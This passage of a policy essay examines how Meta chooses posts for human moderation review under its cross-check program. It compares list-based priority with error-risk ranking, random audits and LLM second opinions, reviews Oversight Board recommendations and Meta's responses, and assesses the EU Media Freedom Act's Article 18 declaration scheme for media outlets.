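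A sample of manageable size would be enough. Suppose that human reviewers get 10% of posts wrong and a model gets 8.7% wrong, a reduction of 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, Meta would need about 7,900 posts for each method if it used separate samples, and probably fewer if both methods judged the same posts. A program that handles several thousand posts a day could get through that many in about two days. The panel would take longer, about four weeks for eight experts at ten minutes a post. To compare the methods separately in Urdu, Portuguese or any other language, Meta would need a sample of similar size in that language.

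The results should show wrongful removals and wrongful clearances separately, along with the number of views at stake and the time each method took. Meta already compares its models with experienced reviewers before using them, so it has much of what the trial requires. In 2023 it also agreed to evaluate ways to give outside researchers access to data on cross-check, but it did not commit to providing that access.

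## Would reviewing the likeliest errors, whoever posted, be fairer?

Under error-risk review, people check the decisions most likely to be wrong, whoever the user is. The platform would not need a list of accounts that qualify for review. Each time its software proposed a penalty, the platform would estimate p, the chance that the post was innocent, and multiply it by F, the harm from a wrongful penalty. Reviewers would start with the largest value of pF and work down until they ran out of time. The platform would then compare their decisions with its estimates and use the differences to improve both the estimates and the software that raised the false alarms.

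Weighting by harm matters because the most likely mistake is not always the worst one. If a removal is 90% likely to be wrong and would do 500 units of harm to an innocent author, its expected harm is 450. A suspension that is only 20% likely to be wrong but would do 5,000 units of harm has an expected harm of 1,000, so a person should review it first. This order assumes the platform applies every penalty that nobody reviews.

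Computer scientists study a similar arrangement called selective prediction, in which a model decides the cases where its confidence is above some threshold and leaves the rest to a person. Related work on learning to defer trains the model to hand over the cases that a person is more likely than the model to get right. The difference matters in moderation because some posts are hard for both software and reviewers. Two Urdu speakers misjudged the Hyderabad newspaper's post, and a third with the same training might have too. The platform should therefore also estimate whether the available reviewer would correct the mistake. Staffing also limits its choice of threshold. Meta has enough staff for a few thousand cross-check reviews a day, so many doubtful cases will never reach a person.

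### A hundred checks for two hundred posts

In an invented example, a platform can review 100 posts a day, its reviewers never make mistakes, and it removes every flagged post that isn't reviewed. Listed accounts have 100 flagged posts, 30 of them wrongly flagged, and each of the 100 would get 1,000,000 views. A ranker has also picked out 100 flagged posts from ordinary accounts as probable mistakes. Of these, 80 were wrongly flagged, but each post would get only 1,000 views.

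| How the platform uses its 100 checks | Innocent posts saved | Views saved |
|---|---|---|
| All on listed accounts | 30 | 30,000,000 |
| All on high-risk ordinary posts | 80 | 80,000 |
| 50 on each group | 55 | 15,040,000 |
| Lottery among all 200 posts (average) | 55 | 15,040,000 |
| Lottery weighted by chance of error (average) | 66 | 8,240,000 |

Checking the ordinary posts saves 50 more authors from a wrongful removal, and checking the listed ones saves almost 30 million more views. To compare these, let a be the author's own loss, measured in lost views. The two policies prevent equal harm when

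30(1,000,000 + a) = 80(1,000 + a),

which gives a = 598,400. If each view would have lasted two seconds, that is about 330 hours of other people's attention. Hardly anyone loses that much with one holiday photograph, but someone whose whole account disappears might. The figure also depends heavily on the audience. If the listed accounts' posts would get only 10,000 views each, the policies tie when the author's loss equals 4,400 views.

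The error rate among listed accounts matters just as much. The example uses 30%, the lowest overturn rate that Meta reported for list-based review. At 90%, the highest, checking the listed accounts saves 90 innocent posts and 90 million views, so the list does better on both measures. A platform that always reviews the same group first will therefore sometimes choose the worse policy. A ranker that scores each post separately can adjust when a faulty classifier starts wrongly flagging prominent accounts' posts, and again once engineers fix it.

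The even split and the simple lottery give the same averages only because the two groups are the same size. If there were 900 high-risk ordinary posts, an even split would give each listed post a 50% chance of a check and each ordinary post a chance of less than 6%. A lottery would give every post a 10% chance. On average, the lottery would save 75 innocent posts, compared with 55 under the even split, but only about 3 million views, compared with 15 million.

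Reviewing only the high-risk posts also leaves some innocent people unprotected. The 30 innocent listed authors all lose their posts, because most flags against the group are right. Like the bus driver, they can complain that the platform protected somebody no more innocent than they were. But the platform has a better answer for them than it had for him, because it doesn't know in advance who is innocent, and the chance that a flag is wrong, unlike fame, is direct evidence of who needs a check. Broome's account still supports giving people with weaker claims some chance. The weighted lottery does this by giving each post tickets in proportion to its chance of being innocent, but it saves about 14 fewer innocent posts than checking only the high-risk group.

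### Mistakes that the software is sure about

Reviewing the most likely errors first depends on knowing which decisions are doubtful. If software wrongly flags a post with very high confidence, the post goes to the bottom of the queue and no one reviews it.

Yadav (2026), who works at Google, measured this problem in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* by testing a cheap commercial model on 142,658 public comments that groups of people had already rated as toxic or not. On a sample of ordinary traffic, when the model gave a 97% probability that a comment was toxic, only 49% of raters agreed on average. A platform that trusted the model's probabilities would rarely check such comments. Adjusting the probabilities to match the raters' past judgements reduced the average gap from 33 percentage points to 13, so a platform should at least do that before ranking comments for review.

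Yadav also found that a model's confidence is a poor guide to which comments people disagree about. When one comment that strongly divided raters was paired with one that did not, the model was more uncertain about the divisive comment 46% of the time, while random guessing would pick it half the time. The model was often most confident about sarcasm and coded language, where people were split. Yadav then asked the model separate questions about each comment, such as whether it was a threat or an insult, and measured how uncertain the answers were. This measure ranked the divisive comment higher 75% of the time.

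The separate questions were better for finding disputes but almost useless for preventing harmful mistakes. Yadav compared ways of choosing comments for human review, assuming that missing a toxic comment was five times as bad as removing a harmless one. Choosing by the model's uncertainty achieved about a third of the improvement over random selection that a perfect choice would have achieved, while choosing by the separate questions achieved about 3%. The uncertainty result was partly luck, because the model's bias happened to push its uncertain scores close to the point where removal became worthwhile. For a platform with well-calibrated probabilities, Yadav recommended ranking comments by the smaller of two expected harms, the harm from removing the comment and the harm from leaving it up. This is the same quantity as the value of an instant check in the earlier expected-cost model.

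A platform therefore has to decide whether its reviewers should only correct likely errors or also judge disputed posts. Journalism about banned groups and posts that quote abuse to condemn it are often disputed, and a person may be the right judge of them even when the software's expected error is small. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) describes another way to find disputed posts. Several AI agents judge a post from different perspectives, and the system compares their reasons as well as their conclusions. This was better at identifying posts that divided human raters than measuring only how much the agents disagreed. The advantage depended on prompting the agents to take different perspectives, since asking the same question repeatedly was not enough.

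Neither method is ready to run a worldwide review queue. Yadav's separate questions lost nearly all their advantage on hate speech from another platform, where they ranked the divisive post higher only 52% of the time. The agents still need testing in other languages, on other platforms, and with human reviewers making the final decisions.

### When the scores are worse for some groups

A ranker that ignores who posted can still protect some groups much better than others. Suppose software flags 1,000 posts in English and 1,000 in Urdu, and is wrong about 200 in each language. The ranker sends 200 posts in each language to equally good reviewers. It was trained on many past English reviews, and 160 of the English posts it selects were wrongly flagged. In Urdu it does little better than chance, and only 50 were. Reviewers correct these mistakes, so the platform wrongly removes 40 English posts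 and 150 Urdu ones. Despite equal initial error rates and equal numbers of reviews, a wrongly flagged post is almost four times as likely to be removed if it is in Urdu.

Using the results of those reviews to allocate reviewers could make things worse. Reviewers overturn 80% of the English flags they see and 25% of the Urdu ones, so a platform that followed overturn rates would take some reviewers away from Urdu, where more mistakes remain. This supports Meta's objection to basing decisions on past overturn rates by region. It would be better to guarantee each language a minimum number of reviews while improving its scores.

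Experiments on selective prediction have found similar gaps. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained models on five datasets and let them abstain when they were least confident. Average accuracy on the remaining cases improved every time, but the worst-served groups gained less and sometimes lost. In one task, models judged how two sentences were logically related and tended to rely on negation words as a shortcut. When the model answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% for the worst.

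When the model classified hair colour in photographs, it became less accurate on the worst group as it abstained more, because its most confident answers there were the most likely to be wrong. On a dataset of online comments from the same source that Yadav later used, abstaining sometimes helped the worst group a little and sometimes harmed it.

Current models are much more accurate than these older ones. But the cause that Jones and colleagues identified could still affect a newer model if it makes more mistakes about one group and is confident in them. They reduced the problem by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before any abstention. Abstaining then helped all the groups. That training requires knowing which group each example belongs to. For moderation, this could mean labelling posts by dialect or subject, which is easier and less intrusive than identifying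 every user's ethnicity or religion.

More recent work is less worrying, though it comes from education. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict how students will answer questions and withhold about 20% of their predictions. The models withheld 19–22% of predictions for female students, male students and those of unspecified gender. They withheld 15–18% for younger students and 22–29% for older ones, a difference the paper attributes mainly to harder mathematics. Similar rates of abstention are reassuring, but they don't prove that the remaining mistakes are equally common, as the English and Urdu posts show.

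### How predicted reach brings status back

If the platform measures F only by the number of views at stake, error-risk review can favor the same accounts as the list without using a list. In the allocation example, each listed post has an expected loss of 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 300,000 views, and each ordinary post has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1,000 = 800, so all listed posts come before ordinary ones. This would be true even if only one flag in 1,000 against listed accounts were wrong, because their expected loss would still be 1,000 views per post.

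Including the author's own loss makes a difference, as the tie at 598,400 views shows, though only a large loss changes the order in that example. The platform could also give each additional viewer less weight. If a post's weight rose by one whenever its audience grew tenfold, a million views would count as 6 and a thousand as 3. The listed posts would then score 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 and the ordinary ones 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so the ordinary posts would be reviewed first. But a flood warning for a million people would then count only twice as much as one for a thousand, which is hard to defend. A simpler compromise is to run two queues, one ranked by expected harm and the other by the chance of error alone. Assigning half the reviewers to each would give the results shown for the even split in the table.

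If a platform predicts reach mainly from follower counts, it will favour prominent accounts even when few people want to see a particular post. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025), which studies the order of human moderation reviews, points out that a post's future views are uncertain at first but become easier to predict as it spreads. The platform could therefore use a post's actual views to update its place in the review queue. This would help a bystander's video that suddenly became popular, but only if the platform had left it visible long enough to attract viewers.

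Meta's ranker includes account status more directly, through its account-sensitivity score. The Oversight Board objected that this score duplicated the list's purpose. The Board suggested that the ranker first select the kinds of decisions that are hard for software and ordinary reviewers, such as those about the speech of marginalised communities. The ranker could then order them by how severe the possible violation is, how likely a mistake is and how likely the post is to go viral. The ranking would still depend partly on reach, but no longer on an account's importance to Meta.

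### Why some checks should be random

Every method so far learns mainly from the posts it selects for review. If the ranker rates a certain kind of flag as nearly always right, reviewers will rarely see one, and the platform will get little evidence if that rating is wrong. The only reliable way to find these mistakes is to have people review a random sample of all penalties, including those the ranker rates as probably correct.

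Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the decision-maker learns the correct answer only for the cases it selected. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that fairness among selected people is a poor guide to fairness in the whole population. A system can choose people so that the selected members of each group look alike, even though the rest of each group still differ. In moderation, reviewers might overturn 80% of the flags they see in every language, while the ranker misses most of the mistaken flags in one language.

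User complaints can't fill the gap either. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, explain in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that successful appeals give a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, assuming the platform was right to reverse its decisions. Only sampling can reveal how many mistakes went unchallenged. The three also write that people in moderation have moved from deciding cases to measuring the quality of automated decisions. They warn that software, appeal reviewers and auditors may all misread a rule in the same way, so a random sample needs auditors who can notice what ordinary reviewers miss.

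A modest random sample would be enough to estimate how many of Meta's removals are wrong. Meta's figures for the third quarter of 2025 imply roughly 5.7 million removals a day, about 570,000 of them wrong. If Meta used 500 of an assumed 5,000 daily checks for a random audit, it would have 15,000 results after 30 days, and could estimate an error rate of 10% to within about half a percentage point. But if one removal in 100 were in Urdu, the sample would include only about 150 Urdu removals, and the margin of error for that language would be about five percentage points. Meta would need to sample languages with few removals more heavily and correct for this when calculating the overall rate.

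The audit's 500 random checks would find about 50 mistakes, whereas 500 checks of posts like those in ranked review, with an overturn rate of 80%, might find 400. Meta would be giving up about 350 corrections a day to learn about the mistakes its ranker misses. But if the audit helped engineers repair a classifier responsible for 2% of wrongful removals, it would prevent more than 11,000 mistakes a day.

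The Oversight Board recommended a continuous audit of a statistically representative sample in its earlier case about breast cancer symptoms. Meta has since published an estimate of its overall error rate, and in the second half of 2025 it launched the first version of a new system for measuring enforcement precision and reviewer performance, according to an appendix Meta published in March 2026. These measurements would be much more useful for judging fairness if Meta broke them down by language and type of violation.

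### What Meta agreed to change

Ranked review is the closest Meta has come to choosing what to review by the risk of error, but listed accounts still get priority with regional reviewers and the specialised Early Response Team. Four of the Oversight Board's recommendations would have moved the program further towards reviewing likely enforcement mistakes regardless of who posted.

Recommendation 15 was that Meta consider having reviewers who can apply all of its rules and exceptions reserve some time for ranked posts. Meta agreed in part. It said it would explore giving these powers to reviewers at every level of cross-check, if they could use them consistently, but didn't promise to reserve any time. The powers matter because some posts break a rule but should stay up under an exception. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) counted just 44 decisions under its newsworthiness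 exception in the year to June 2025, 20 of them for politicians. We can't tell from this how many other posts deserved the exception, because most never reached anyone who could grant it.

In recommendation 19, the Board asked Meta to stop automatically putting listed accounts first and leaving much of ranked review dependent on spare time. Meta again agreed only in part. It interpreted this as a request to stop favouring the list unless it could give reviewers of other posts more powers, which it again promised to explore. Those powers would help the posts reviewers reached, but not a ranked post that timed out while they were busy with listed accounts.

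Reserving time would help those posts but delay some listed ones. On the invented election day described earlier, a regional team had 100 reviews for 60 listed posts and 150 ranked ones. If Meta reserved 50 reviews for ranked posts, each ranked post's chance of review would rise from 27% to 33%, but ten listed posts would have to wait until the next day. After a week, 70 listed posts would be waiting, all still visible under Meta's usual rule. Reserving reviews therefore works much better if the platform also hides the more dangerous listed posts or limits how long they can stay up without a decision.

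Meta fully accepted recommendation 18, which advised against running cross-check with a backlog. But it keeps the ranked queue short partly by letting posts time out, so a short queue doesn't prove that people are reviewing them. If the ranker selects 150 posts and reviewers check 40 before the other 110 time out, the queue is empty but reviewers never checked 73% of the posts. Meta should report that percentage along with any backlog.

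Meta was more reluctant about recommendation 27, on using overturn rates to decide how to treat flagged posts. In 2023, it refused to base new decisions on those rates. By March 2026, it had built an internal dashboard that includes overturn rates among the trends it uses to assess enforcement measures, and it declared the recommendation complete. It still maintained that decisions should not rest solely on the rates. That limit is reasonable and leaves room for review based on the risk of error, but Meta did not report any decision that the dashboard had changed.

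The same appendix describes a safeguard that comes closer to the Board's idea. Meta keeps banks of images and videos that it has found to break its rules, and removes new posts that match them. A single wrong entry can cause many wrongful removals. When an entry suddenly produces an unusually high number of matches, Meta now pauses enforcement so that someone can review it. If nobody does so within the target time, Meta permanently stops enforcing that entry. In ranked review, by contrast, the penalty applies if nobody gets to the post.

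One such check can protect everyone who shared the image, however few followers they have. If an entry wrongly matches 10,000 posts with 100 views each, correcting it protects as many views as correcting an error on a celebrity's post with a million views, and it helps 10,000 authors instead of one. A platform that ranked the sources of its errors for review, as well as individual posts, could correct many more errors with the same number of reviewers.

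### More reviewers or a second model

Meta also uses Dynamic Multi Review, which sends a post that someone has already reviewed to other reviewers until a majority agrees. The number of reviews depends on factors such as how fast the post is spreading, how many views it has and how much harm it could do. In describing these factors, Meta does not mention a list of accounts. Meta invested more in this system after the March 2025 consultation that Turner described.

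This could extend better review to many people who would never qualify for the list. But the system only rechecks human decisions, so it doesn't help people when software removes their posts without human review. It also concentrates on posts where a mistake would matter most, which are not necessarily the ones where a mistake is most likely.

Having several people review each post also means reviewing fewer posts. Suppose each reviewer independently makes mistakes on 10% of posts, and the platform asks a third reviewer only when the first two disagree. Each post then takes 2.18 reviews on average, so 100 reviews cover about 46 posts. If 80% of the flags are wrong, majority decisions correct about 36 wrongful removals. Using the same 100 reviews on 100 different posts corrects 72 and wrongly clears only two posts that break the rules. While many probable mistakes remain unreviewed, reviewers'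 time is therefore better spent on those than on second or third opinions, unless a post is unusually important or its first reviewer was unsure.

Software can provide additional opinions much more cheaply. In January 2025 Meta announced that it had begun using large language models to give a second opinion on some posts before applying a penalty. At the price Yadav paid for the cheap commercial model, $0.000025 a comment, checking 100 million posts a day would cost $2,500, although posts with images or long videos would cost more. On a test of 56 comments, Yadav found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between this model and 13 of 14 much more expensive ones. The test was too small to prove that they are equally accurate, but at this price a platform no longer has to reserve every second look for a few accounts.

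Meta would still have to decide what to do when the models disagree. Suppose a second model checks all 5.7 million daily removals, judges 90% of them correctly, and makes its mistakes independently of the first system. It will disagree with about 513,000 of the 570,000 wrongful removals and about 513,000 of the 5.13 million correct ones. If Meta cancels the penalty whenever the models disagree, it will prevent nine-tenths of its wrongful removals but leave up about half a million violations a day. If it asks people to settle the disagreements instead, they will have more than a million posts to review each day and time for only a few thousand.

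By August 2025, Meta had cut weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since it began trying to reduce them. It is unclear how much of this came from the second opinions, because Meta had also shifted its enforcement towards the most serious violations, and a platform that removes fewer posts has fewer chances to remove one wrongly. Meta's efforts to reduce mistakes also made violent and graphic content more common on Facebook, and the company took further steps to limit it.

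A second opinion also adds little when both models learned from the same past decisions, because they are likely to share mistakes. Meta could reduce this risk by using two models with different training, sending the most harmful disagreements to human reviewers, and adding some posts the models agree on to its random audit.

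## Should the criteria for extra review be public, and should anyone be able to apply?

A platform that chooses most posts for review by their risk of error may still want a list of accounts that get extra review, because staff can know things before any software has data on them. For example, they may know that an election is coming, or that a government's supporters are about to report a dissident's posts in bulk. If the platform keeps a list, outsiders need to know how accounts get onto it and what they can do when accounts that belong on it are missing.

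For years, which accounts got extra review depended largely on whom Meta's staff happened to think of. Until September 2020, most employees could add an account to the cross-check list, according to Meta's explanation of the program. Any employee can still request an addition, but now only a designated group can make one. Even so, the Oversight Board found that the criteria were clearer for business partners and government leaders than for journalists and civil society groups.

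Published criteria would make the choices less arbitrary. Two reporters with similar work could expect the same decision, and one whom Meta had left out could point to the criterion she meets. If spending a certain amount on advertising guarantees an account a check, users could see the threshold and argue about it. But accounts that qualify would still have an advantage. The bus driver would know why he doesn't qualify, but Meta still wouldn't have to check his photograph.

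Opening the list to applications could even make his position worse. On the invented election day, the regional team had time for only 40 ranked posts after reviewing those from listed accounts. If successful applicants added another 40 flagged posts a day, the team would have no time for ranked posts. A platform that accepts applications therefore needs to limit how much of its reviewers' time the list can use.

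### The Board's rules and Meta's answers

The Oversight Board made recommendations on how accounts should join and leave the list, and who should know about it. The table gives Meta's 2023 responses.

| The Board's proposal | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Separate lists for public-interest and business accounts | In part: "wherever possible" |
| Clear public criteria | In part: fuller descriptions of the categories, but not all the specific tests |
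| Applications from users who meet the criteria | Refused |
| Nominations by users and civil society groups | In part: would explore a formal process for civil society groups |
| Approval of each entry by people on different teams | In part: training, audits and quality checks instead |
| An audit of every entry at least once a year | In part: already done for most entries |
| Removal from the list for repeated violations | In part: violations bring an earlier audit |
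| Public marking of state, candidate, media and business accounts | Refused |
| Notice to people who report a marked account | Refused |
| Notice to listed users, with a right to decline | Would look for another way to let users decline |

Some of Meta's partial acceptances left out the central part of the proposal. The Board wanted more than one employee to approve each entry, which would make it harder for one person to add a favoured advertiser. Meta replied that a second approver would take staff away from urgent cases, and that it sometimes has to list an account quickly. Meta could still act quickly if it let one employee protect an account for three days and had the entry lapse unless someone on another team confirmed it.

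The quality checks that Meta offered instead were still in development at the end of 2024. In its report on the second half of that year, Meta also said it was exploring tools to show how, when and why its teams add or remove cross-check tags. It had limited the creation of new tags because unnecessary ones can accidentally block enforcement. Until Meta can see who tagged an account and why, it will struggle to show that its staff follow any criteria, whether or not they are public.

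It also matters which staff decide who qualifies. In 2023 Meta's Global Operations organisation decided for three of the six categories, and the Legal and Partnerships teams decided for the other three. Meta said those teams had specialised knowledge. They probably did, but a partnerships team may also have to keep the businesses it assesses happy. The Board wanted specialised staff, independent of political and economic influence, to judge every entry.

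Governments could get extra review more easily than most. The Board wanted officials and ministries to qualify only under the public criteria. Meta instead aims for parity, so if it lists one national ministry, it lists all of that government's ministries. This prevents favouritism between ministries, but it also protects minor ministries that never asked, while human rights groups have to wait for someone to notice them.

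Meta and the Board also disagreed about users who keep breaking the rules. The Board proposed a system of strikes, with warnings and appeals, that could end in removal from the list. Meta answered that past violations don't make the next mistake less harmful, whether to the community or to "Meta's business interests". The point about harm is sound, since software can wrongly flag a frequent offender. But a record of violations makes it more likely that the next flagged post breaks the rules, so leaving it up is harder to justify. Meta could keep human review for these accounts but take down their flagged posts without waiting for it. By the end of 2024, its regional teams could at least flag persistent violators for removal from the list before the annual audit.

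### Would openness help people cheat?

Meta refused to take applications partly because it expected people to "target, game, and compromise" the program. It also feared that good applications would get lost among bad ones. It argued against marking accounts publicly, saying that attackers would single them out and file more false reports against them, and that drawing attention to an account's status could lead to more harmful posts.

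How serious these risks are depends on what Meta would publish. Category names would help evaders very little, and Meta already publishes them. Knowing that cabinet ministers are listed, for example, doesn't help anyone else qualify. Exact thresholds are riskier when they are easy to meet dishonestly. If 100,000 followers were enough, people could buy fake ones. Meta has considered using the number of past wrongful penalties as a criterion, and someone who knew the number required might post borderline material to accumulate them. A place on the ballot or membership of a press council is much harder to fake. Meta could reduce the danger by choosing criteria that still work when everyone knows them. Publishing an advertising threshold might embarrass Meta, but it is hard to see how it would help anyone cheat, because paying for ads is the legitimate way to meet it.

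Operating details deserve more secrecy than eligibility criteria. An evader who knew which violations stay up during review, or how long the queue was that day, could time a post to get the most views before its removal. The Board asked Meta to publish basic information about its mistake-prevention systems, but accepted that Meta might summarise some points to make evasion harder. It also proposed that Meta give vetted outside researchers access to more sensitive data. Meta's worry about evasion is therefore a good reason to withhold the ranker's cutoff score, but a poor one to withhold the criteria for journalists.

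The number of applications is a practical problem. Suppose a million people applied and each application took ten minutes to assess. That would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 90 people, some of whom would need to know the politics of countries where Meta has few staff. Assessment would take much less time if applicants had to show a credential that someone else had already checked. This would favour established organisations over lone activists, so Meta would also need to accept nominations for people without one.

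Publishing names is more dangerous than publishing criteria, but the danger varies with the account. Everyone already knows that a president's account is an attractive target, but a hostile government could infer from a mark on a dissident's account that Meta considers her important and at risk. The Board proposed mandatory marks only for state actors, political candidates, media, business partners and other public figures listed for commercial reasons, and would have let everyone else choose whether to be marked. Meta hardly addressed this distinction in its refusal, although its concern for individual safety is strongest for the people the Board had exempted. Journalists are the difficult case, because the Board's category of "all media actors" could include a reporter in hiding as well as a television network. Exempting individuals at risk would be better than having no marks at all.

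A mark could also attract thieves, since a hijacked account is more useful to a spammer if its posts stay up during review. It might deter people who file false reports in bulk, because a guaranteed human check makes those reports less likely to succeed. They would do better to target someone without a mark. Meta pointed out that false reports against listed accounts would still waste reviewers' time.

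Both the thief and a listed user who wants to abuse the program benefit mainly from the delay. If Meta hid severe violations immediately and reviewed them afterwards, knowing that an account was on the list would help them much less. Secrecy is also a weak defence against listed users. Business partners have their own contacts at Meta, and anyone whose flagged posts repeatedly stay up for days can guess that they are on the list.

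Meta's refusal to warn people who report a listed account depends on its refusal to mark accounts publicly. The Board wanted Meta to tell these people that special procedures applied and that a decision might take longer, but only when the account was already publicly marked. Without marks, the notice would reveal that the account was on the list, so Meta's objection is consistent. But someone who reports a threat from a listed account may wait days for action without knowing to expect a delay. If she knew, she could save the evidence and warn others sooner.

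Meta eventually compromised on letting users decline extra review. They can now fill in a form asking to be left off the list, and Meta promises to review each request, but it won't confirm whether they were on the list or whether it has removed them. A politician who wants to renounce special treatment therefore can't show voters that the request succeeded. Meta had argued that opting out affects more than the user, because the program also protects the public's access to accurate information. This is a fair point about an election candidate, but it is hard to reconcile with secrecy, since people can't know whose posts Meta is protecting on their behalf.

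### What happened to nominations

Meta refused to take applications but said it would use nominations to make the list more representative. It planned to work with its Trusted Partners, a network that in 2023 included more than 400 non-governmental organisations, humanitarian agencies, researchers and human rights defenders from 113 countries. These groups may know of a threatened journalist in a country where Meta has no staff, and they can vouch for people who would never find an application form.

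By the end of 2024, Meta had set up a standard process for its human rights and stakeholder engagement teams to nominate accounts, before elections and during routine work. It had also taught civil society groups how cross-check could help vulnerable people, and trained the staff who handle Trusted Partners' urgent complaints to use the nomination process. It then declared the recommendation complete.

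The Board's test for completion had included a count, by country, of accounts added through civil society. Meta decided not to publish one, citing "constraints on our data procurement and externalization teams", so outsiders can't tell how many accounts the new process has added. Meta didn't cite security, which wouldn't justify withholding the count, at least for countries with many entries, because the count names no one and wouldn't help anyone evade enforcement. The Board had also wanted ordinary users to be able to nominate others, but Meta's process doesn't appear to let them.

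Other work on the list slowed at the same time. While expanding cross-check, Meta moved its regional teams into the final layer of review, which left them without the capacity to look for new accounts regularly or to vet them. It also postponed its promised definitions of the categories until the expansion was finished. A year later, Meta's report on the second half of 2025 described a formal process for regional teams to nominate accounts before important local events. Meta planned to spend 2026 considering whether those teams should also help evaluate accounts before elections and during unexpected political crises. This should bring in more local knowledge, but the people who know about a case still have to persuade someone inside Meta to act on it.

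### A legal right to apply

European law gives news organisations something close to the open application that Meta called unfeasible. Article 18 of the European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024), which has applied since August 2025, lets organisations declare to very large online platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) that they are media providers. If a platform wants to remove a declared provider's post or reduce its visibility for breaking the platform's own terms, it must normally give its reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply before it decides.

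The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (2026) explain who qualifies. Besides giving contact details for itself and its overseer, a provider must declare that it:

- is a media service provider and meets the Act's rules on disclosing its ownership
- is editorially independent of EU member states, political parties, other countries and any entities those other countries control or finance
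- answers to a media regulator in at least one member state, or follows a widely recognised system of self-regulation, such as a press council
- publishes AI-generated material only under human review or editorial control.

Follower counts and advertising budgets are irrelevant, and even freelancers can qualify if journalism is their profession.

The right does not apply when a platform acts against illegal content, protects minors, or carries out its duty to reduce systemic risks under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. In a crisis, the platform can allow less than 24 hours for a reply. The exception for systemic risks could be wide, because those risks include threats to elections and public health, which many of a platform's own rules also cover.

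A chance to reply could correct mistakes that another reviewer would miss. With this right, the Hyderabad newspaper could have explained before the removal that it was only reporting the Taliban's announcement. But Article 18 does not guarantee the several layers of review that cross-check provides, and a platform that reads the reply carelessly can still make the same mistake.

The delay is also shorter than under cross-check. At the rate assumed earlier, a violating post reaches half of its eventual audience in 24 hours, compared with 97% in five days. If both kinds of mistake are again equally harmful, and the platform always decides correctly after the reply, waiting does less harm than immediate removal when

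(1 − p) × ½ < p,

which is true when p, the share of innocent posts, is more than a third. That may well be realistic for professional news organisations, but nobody has published the figure.

### How platforms have applied it

Getting the protection has been harder than the law suggests. In *Lost and found*, Bergmann (2026) described the search for the declaration forms as a scavenger hunt. He advises the European Broadcasting Union, an association of mainly public broadcasters that campaigns for these protections. In March 2026, YouTube made media organisations declare each account separately, TikTok asked for a Word document by email, X used a Google form, LinkedIn accepted declarations by email, and Snapchat had no process in place. Bergmann praised only Meta, whose form let an organisation declare all its Facebook and Instagram accounts at once by ticking boxes.

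The European scheme weakens Meta's claim that applications are unworkable. It is narrower than the one the Board proposed, since it covers only the media and outside bodies do some of the vetting, but Meta could copy both features. When a platform reasonably doubts that a provider is subject to a regulator or press council, it has to ask that body. If the body confirms it and the provider meets the other conditions, the European Commission expects the platform to accept the declaration immediately. Platforms also have to publish the declarations, so civil society groups and fact-checkers can find and flag false ones. The Commission wants the published declarations to be machine-readable. Europe already has a public register of accounts with extra protection, and platforms could use it to measure whether attackers single them out.

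It is less clear whether the protection works. In September, Pitz (2026, *Ein Privileg, das kaum ankommt*) reported Bergmann's claim that platforms were still deleting media posts and quietly reducing their visibility, often without the required notice. The European Federation of Journalists also believed platforms were breaking the rule. Yet neither Bergmann nor the federation could name a case in which a platform had deleted a registered outlet's content, and nor could the German publishers' and journalists' associations or the broadcaster ZDF. TikTok, which Bergmann singled out, denied the accusation. The lack of examples weakens the complaint, though an outlet may find it hard to prove that a platform has reduced its visibility. Platforms have begun publishing reports on how often they intervene, but Pitz found the picture incomplete.

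### A privileged class of speakers?

Even Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, uses the word "privilege" in the title of its page *Article 18 ‘Media privilege’*. While the EU was negotiating the law, groups including Wikimedia and the Electronic Frontier Foundation attacked this special status as a threat to free expression. Pitz recounts that they feared manipulative organisations would obtain it and distort public debate. They also thought that platforms' recommendation algorithms and the concentration of the advertising market did journalism more harm than wrongful removals did.

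The declaration is open to abuse because much of it is taken on trust. Providers may upload evidence of their editorial independence, but a platform should not reject a declaration for lacking it. A regulator can confirm that it oversees a broadcaster without showing that the broadcaster is independent, and a government that controls both could protect its own propaganda. The 24-hour limit and the exceptions for illegal content and systemic risks contain some of the damage.

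A provider would not lose its status for repeated violations. The Commission thinks a platform should accept or reject declarations without considering whether the provider's posts break the platform's terms. The Board's rule for cross-check is the opposite, but each rule suits its purpose. Cross-check is a favour that a company gives under its own rules, so the company can reasonably withdraw it from people who keep breaking them. Article 18 is meant to protect the press from those rules. If breaking them ended the protection, a platform that wrongly penalised a newspaper often enough could also take away the newspaper's right to object.

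Some publishers still thought the law gave platforms too much power. The German newspaper publishers' association wanted platforms to be able to block journalism only if it was illegal. European media associations later asked for regulators or press councils to make the final decision. Papaevangelou and van Drunen (2026) argue in *Institutionalising platform dependence* that the law may entrench the power it was meant to limit, because it leaves essential parts of the procedure to platforms. They think the EU underestimates platforms' material interests and relies too much on fair procedure, and they call for structural measures instead. The hidden forms and the platforms' final say over each post support their argument. But giving regulators the final say would create a different danger where the government controls them, so an independent press council is the safer choice.

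Article 18 replaces a company's private judgement of who matters with public criteria, and gives rejected applicants reasons and a way to challenge the decision. For a small newspaper that no one at Meta has heard of, this is a great improvement on cross-check. But Article 18 does nothing for a bystander who films police violence on her phone. She is not a professional and has no press council to vouch for her, so a platform can remove her video without notice, even if it would have to give a newspaper 24 hours to defend the same footage.

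## Is human review better spent on appeals open to everyone?

The bystander can usually appeal after a platform removes her video, even without a press card, a large following or a place on a list. A platform that stopped guaranteeing human checks to prominent accounts could move the reviewers who do those checks to appeals from everyone. It would act first, and a person would then review the decisions that someone disputed.

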